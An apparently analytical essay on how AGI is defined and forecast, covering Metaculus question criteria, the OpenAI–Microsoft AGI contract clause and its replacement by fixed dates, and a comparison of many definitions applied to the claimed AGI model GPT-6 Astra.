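The harder Metaculus question fits this pattern. Its median was July 2032 in an August 2025 copy from Metaculus, September 2032 in a March 2026 copy at Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July 2026. The passage of time alone should have moved it to around 2034, but it moved only three months. Some of this apparent optimism could come from Metaculus dropping one of the MMLU requirements.

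The criteria help explain why forecasters were still waiting. A model can get much better at programming and mathematics without learning to finish *Montezuma's Revenge*, and companies have little reason to spend money on teaching it to do so.

Forecasters' own explanations don't help much in working out how much of the delay comes from the criteria and how much from their views about AI. Metaculus lets users propose "key factors" and vote on them. In October 2025, a Chinese war over Taiwan led with 27 votes, followed by an AI becoming an art student in Vienna with 22. The reliability of AI agents had one vote, and delays in power supply and chip exports had none.

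### Better questions about AGI

The easiest improvement would be to ask the same people several questions. If AI Impacts showed each respondent both of its definitions side by side, anyone who answered 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations would see the conflict and could explain it. Randomly assigning each respondent one definition is a good way to measure the effect of the wording, but it can't show what a person would say after thinking about both.

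Forecasters should also stop editing questions after people have started to answer them. When a criterion is broken, they could open a corrected question and leave the old one running, to show how much the correction changes the forecast. They could also pay somebody to run the tests. Metaculus would learn more by spending a few thousand pounds on trying new models on *Montezuma's Revenge* than by collecting another hundred forecasts of when somebody else will try them.

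Published dates need to appear with their conditions, as "2050, if it happens before 2100" does in the table above. Sarma and colleagues recommend a more useful kind of condition, in which forecasters estimate how the date would change under different policies or levels of investment. A minister can't do much with a median of 2042, but she could use an estimate that a limit on training computation would delay AGI by ten years when deciding whether to impose one.

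Questions that resolve soon let us check the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and AI had reached 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the progress the experts expected in eight months had appeared in under three weeks. This is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that their date for AGI is too late, and nobody could have learned it from the AGI question itself.

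### Microsoft's licence and the $100 billion definition

A bad definition makes a forecast misleading, and in a contract it may lose a company billions of dollars. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had a clause that depended on AGI for almost seven years. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the clause's wording changed.

| Date | How AGI would be established | What depended on it |
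|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board would declare it | Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023 agreement, reported December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research methods |
| February 2026 | No change | No change |
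| April 2026 | No procedure needed | Neither the licence nor the payments |

OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Its Charter already defined AGI by "most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. The board's power to declare AGI gave OpenAI a way out of the licence, while Microsoft risked paying for years of research and then losing access to the most valuable result. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the clause was also meant to serve the public by stopping a single company from owning the commercial rights to AGI.

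In practice, the board could not have used this power lightly, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing, and a doubtful declaration of AGI would have endangered both. But Microsoft had to count on OpenAI continuing to need it.

According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive.

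This definition protected Microsoft much better because OpenAI could no longer end the licence by announcing that a clever model was AGI. It first needed a system capable of earning the investors their full return. As a definition of AGI, this had the usual weakness of profit tests, since a narrow product could also earn $100 billion.

The definition was also less exact than a sum of money makes it sound. It required the *ability* to generate the profit, which might not mean having earned it. Suppose a new system is expected to make $10 billion a year for ten years. OpenAI could argue that the system had the ability on the day it was finished, and Microsoft could argue that nobody would know until the tenth year. The companies would then be disputing a sales forecast instead of the nature of intelligence, which is easier but could still take a long time to resolve.

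### The expert panel

The companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company and Microsoft took a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) listed what would happen under the new terms:

- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI, with safety guardrails.
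- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- Revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.

Microsoft had escaped its worst risk, which was losing access to OpenAI's models once AGI arrived. It had also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. OpenAI gave up its power to decide alone whether AGI had been reached, and the clause lost most of its original public purpose, since a commercial partner would now keep access to AGI for years after it arrived.

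AGI was still worth a lot of money to OpenAI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the later deal, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20 per cent of revenue. On revenue of $20 billion, that would be $4 billion a year, which OpenAI could stop paying once the panel agreed that it had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want a strict panel. Microsoft's announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, what definition they would apply or how long they could take.

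Leaders of both companies were playing down the concept of AGI. The Decoder noted that Altman had questioned the term's usefulness only two months before signing a contract that relied on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed the idea of companies declaring their own AGI milestones, which is at least consistent with insisting on a panel.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. The same day, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the two companies' agreement had not changed. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it remained the same, but the statement didn't include the definition, so investors couldn't learn from it what would count as AGI.

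### Why fixed dates replaced it

Two months later, the main terms no longer depended on AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

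| | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The right to sell all its products through any cloud provider; a limit on its total payments | The chance to end the payments early by reaching AGI; its share of Microsoft's sales |
| Microsoft | Payments that AGI can't interrupt; no more revenue share to OpenAI | Exclusivity; any payments above the cap or after 2030 |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft had been paying out 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure.

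The immediate reason for the new deal was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their contract. This had little to do with defining intelligence. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) observes that OpenAI already had arrangements with Amazon and Google, so the deal seemed to approve what was happening anyway. Microsoft also had reason to keep OpenAI healthy, because OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion.

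The cloud dispute explains why they renegotiated in April, but they could have settled it and kept the panel. A simple example shows why a clause like this can appeal to both sides at first and become a problem later. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $4 billion at the end of each year for five years, unless a panel has verified AGI by then. OpenAI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of that happening each year, so it expects to pay

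4 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) ≈ $10.8 billion

Microsoft thinks the chance is 5 per cent a year. With 0.95 in place of 0.8, it expects to receive about $17.2 billion. Each side thinks the deal favours it, and they can sign without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

This works only while both companies trust that they will be able to recognise AGI. In 2019 AGI seemed far off, and a vague definition caused them almost no trouble. By 2026 a dispute was plausible, and it would have involved billions of dollars, a panel with no precedents and two companies that still had to work together. A date requires no panel, and accountants can put a value on it. Neither company can bring it forward by building a better model or delay it by disputing whether a model is AGI.

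In September 2026, less than five months after the April deal replaced the October 2025 terms, Brockman said that AGI had arrived. Under the old terms, if his statement had been a formal declaration and the panel had agreed with it, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue and Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights. Under the April terms, his announcement changed neither the licence nor the payments.

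That made it much easier for OpenAI to announce AGI. While a declaration of AGI could cost Microsoft money, Microsoft had a strong reason to demand evidence and a procedure for experts to examine it. The two companies removed a serious source of conflict when they gave up the clause, but they also gave up the only known arrangement that would have required OpenAI to prove its claim to somebody with an interest in rejecting it.

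## Whether the definitions agree about one system: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, OpenAI's president and the head of its chip supplier had said AGI was here. Neither named a test, so the best way to judge their claims is to apply each existing definition to Astra.

### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

Brockman told reporters at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended it with "Welcome to the AGI era." He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

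In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads this as a claim about history, like dating the start of the smartphone era, rather than a report that Astra had passed a test. The date may remain unclear even in hindsight. 吴 cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to find the turning point afterwards.

OpenAI made no formal claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), the company's official account listed benchmark results and didn't use the term. The article adds that Brockman relied on the definition "generally smarter than humans", which it wrongly attributes to the Charter. That definition doesn't specify a test either.

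Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, Information Age reports. Yet in late 2025 he had said, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*.

Huang wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived. In the same post he gave the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra and said that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. He had a commercial reason to make the claim, though that doesn't make it wrong.

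He has used at least two definitions. In 2023, according to HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*, he meant software that could do reasonably well on tests approximating normal human intelligence, a definition Astra arguably meets. In March 2026 he accepted Lex Fridman's test of building a $1 billion company, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* notes that he was thinking of an app that goes viral and then fades. He said 100,000 such AI agents would have zero chance of building another Nvidia.

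### The AGI Society's comparison

The most systematic comparison is the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026). The Society took tests from a survey presented at its 2020 conference and added newer benchmarks, DeepMind's levels, the Marcus–Brundage tasks, and tests for robots and driverless cars. The paper's table lists what each test evaluates and what is known about Astra.

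Astra has direct results on some tests. ARC Prize ran it on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI published scores for mathematics, programming, computer use and professional work. For other tests, including the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the Society could offer only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. The Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence. For example, there is no known result for Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

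Results from earlier models are limited evidence of how Astra would perform. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test depended on its persona, so Astra might not repeat it. Newer models can also be worse than older ones at particular tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on independent tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

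The Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems, such as the discovery of the Navier–Stokes proof.

### Closed problems and office work

Astra's scores vary widely with the kind of task.

| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems with definite answers | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
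| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do programming and system administration by typed commands | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows across several applications | 41.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and somebody can check the answer, but still fails often when the work is long and the goal vague. The scores fit that explanation, but they don't show how far Astra is from human ability because they come without human scores for comparison. Its 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench would be close to human level if experienced office workers completed only half the benchmark under the same conditions, but far below it if they completed nearly all. Either way, an assistant that fails nearly three workflows in five needs a lot of supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's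 "highly autonomous".

Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the GDPval workplace tasks. The ranking compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether either beats a professional, but it does make it harder to argue that Astra was the model that crossed an economic threshold.

Brockman gave his own standard earlier in 2026, when he said he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World quotes him as expecting AI that could do "almost any intellectual task" people do on a computer, though he thought its abilities would still be "jagged". OSWorld 2.0 is a reasonable test of that standard. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 per cent in about 75. That is good progress, but Astra doesn't yet meet Brockman's standard because it still falls short on more than a quarter of the test.

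### One or two of Marcus's ten tasks

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games it played, which he had long argued AI should do. But he didn't know how robust that ability was, and as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, which requires eight. Three days later he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site.

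His estimate didn't come from a formal test, and Diario TI doesn't name the tasks he had in mind. There is some public evidence on five of them:

- *Video games.* Astra beat the median human's efficiency on most ARC-AGI-3 levels and finished *Portal*. But the ARC games are small, *Portal* is old and famous, and the bet calls for almost any new game.
- *Converting proofs.* Critics found that Astra's Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written one, and the bet requires 20 successes out of 20.
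- *Legal briefs.* An executive at Harvey, a legal AI company, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra worked like "a discerning lawyer". That is a business partner's opinion, with no count of invented cases.
- *Bug-free code.* A score of 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench gives little reason to expect 10,000 flawless lines.
- *Scientific discovery.* Axios reports that Astra helped to improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, which is well short of a Nobel Prize.

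No known test measures Astra's performance on the tasks involving films, novels, obituaries, Pulitzer-calibre books or screenplays. The game and proof tasks seem most likely to count towards Marcus's "one or two", though a strict judge could reasonably reject both.

Forrester, the consultancy that accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, scored Astra against its own definition of AGI, published in August 2025, as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra wrote its own software libraries during a game, which Forrester counted as building tools. It only just passed on learning, because what it learned disappeared at the end of the run, and collaboration was its weakest area.

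Forrester deserves credit for writing down its standard a year early, but the first of its four stages requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could therefore qualify as "competent AGI" without being general or autonomous, although Forrester's main definition requires both.

### The verdicts side by side

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
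|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, stage one | Effective work in one domain under close supervision | Built tools during a game; learning lost after each run | Met, by Forrester's own scoring |
| Chen and colleagues | Adequate conversation and expert-level work in several fields | High scores in mathematics and science | Met, since they think earlier models qualified |
| Brockman, earlier in 2026 | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Not met |
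| Marcus–Brundage bet | Eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate | Not met |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks on ten mental abilities | No official score; no lasting memory of what it learns | Not met on memory; mostly untested |
| ARC Prize | Learn any human skill as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Untested outside small games |
| OpenAI Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on business workflows, with no human comparison | Untested |
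| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult on most tasks | No comparison with a sample of adults | Untested |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Four tasks by one system | No known attempt at the Atari game | Untested |
| Huang, March 2026 | Build a company worth $1 billion | No known attempt | Untested |

The definitions don't agree about Astra, but half of the verdicts are "untested", so the conflict is smaller than the September headlines suggested. A researcher could easily fill some of the gaps by running Astra on *Montezuma's Revenge* or marking the sample tasks in *A Definition of AGI* by hand. The Charter's definition would be much harder to test, because someone would have to decide what "most" work means and then measure people doing it.

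### Which disagreements are about facts?

Toby Walsh and Brockman disagree about what counts as AGI, and no further test of Astra will show which of them is using the term correctly. Walsh takes the "G" to cover all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he was sure people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra can't, and he is probably right. But Brockman could accept every example without changing his view, because he had already said that AGI would be jagged. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* notes that Ethan Mollick has used the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others.

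Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejects the claim for a different reason. She told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. That is a better reason to withhold judgement than to conclude, as she does, that Astra hasn't achieved AGI.

According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus holds that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions because nobody has shown that its gains in areas such as programming extend to its abilities in general. Whether they do is largely a factual question that wider testing could answer.

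People also dispute how far to trust the published numbers. Live Science reports that OpenAI listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent in a draft announcement and 99.9 per cent on the live page. ARC Prize recorded both scores, at different reasoning settings, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine result with a better one. OpenAI also changed the hallucination rate it reported for Astra from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, blamed the shifting figures on "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes to find the highest score.

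The testing firm Artificial Analysis put the hallucination rate at 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for Sol. The two rates give very different impressions of how far a user can trust the model, though they don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests. The difference matters here because several definitions depend on reliability.

### Scoring the definitions themselves

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from June 2026, offers a way to judge definitions of AGI before applying them to a machine. It asks how well a definition could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived, using five criteria:

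- *Testability:* whether competent people could agree on the result of a test.
- *Breadth:* whether a system must succeed across fields set in advance, or on tasks it wasn't prepared for.
- *Autonomy:* whether the definition specifies if a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
- *Comparison:* whether it specifies whom or what the system must match.
- *Stability:* whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

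The paper scores one example of each main approach.

| Approach | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic effect (OpenAI Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human ability profile (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
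| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

It also rates the view that AGI shouldn't have a single definition as low on testability, and leaves the other criteria blank. It deliberately computes no total. A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule.

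The criteria are sensible, but the scores are less reliable. One researcher chose the examples and scored them, and nobody has yet tested whether a second person would reach the same marks, which seems doubtful. The paper describes the Charter's position on autonomy as unstated, although the Charter requires "highly autonomous systems". In the first row, the researcher scored a composite they had constructed themselves, and its vagueness partly explains its low marks. An economic definition with a fixed date, share of jobs and cost, such as Karnofsky's, would probably do better than the Charter. Astra's results also weaken the case for the high mark given to testing learning efficiency, because the same model got two very different scores depending on whose memory software it used.

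The framework would not have settled the September dispute, and the paper doesn't claim it can end such disagreements. Huang's claim would have failed the first step because his post contained nothing to measure. Brockman would have had to name a set of tasks, a comparison group and someone to certify the result. The audit would have recorded Nvidia's investment in OpenAI and Brockman's position there, without treating either as evidence that the claims were false.

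After that, someone would still have to choose a definition. The paper argues that this choice should be open to public challenge, and that governments need to be able to contest, certify and revise definitions written by companies. It also accepts that the best choice depends on the purpose, so a regulator and the parties to a contract could both apply the framework correctly to Astra and still adopt different thresholds.
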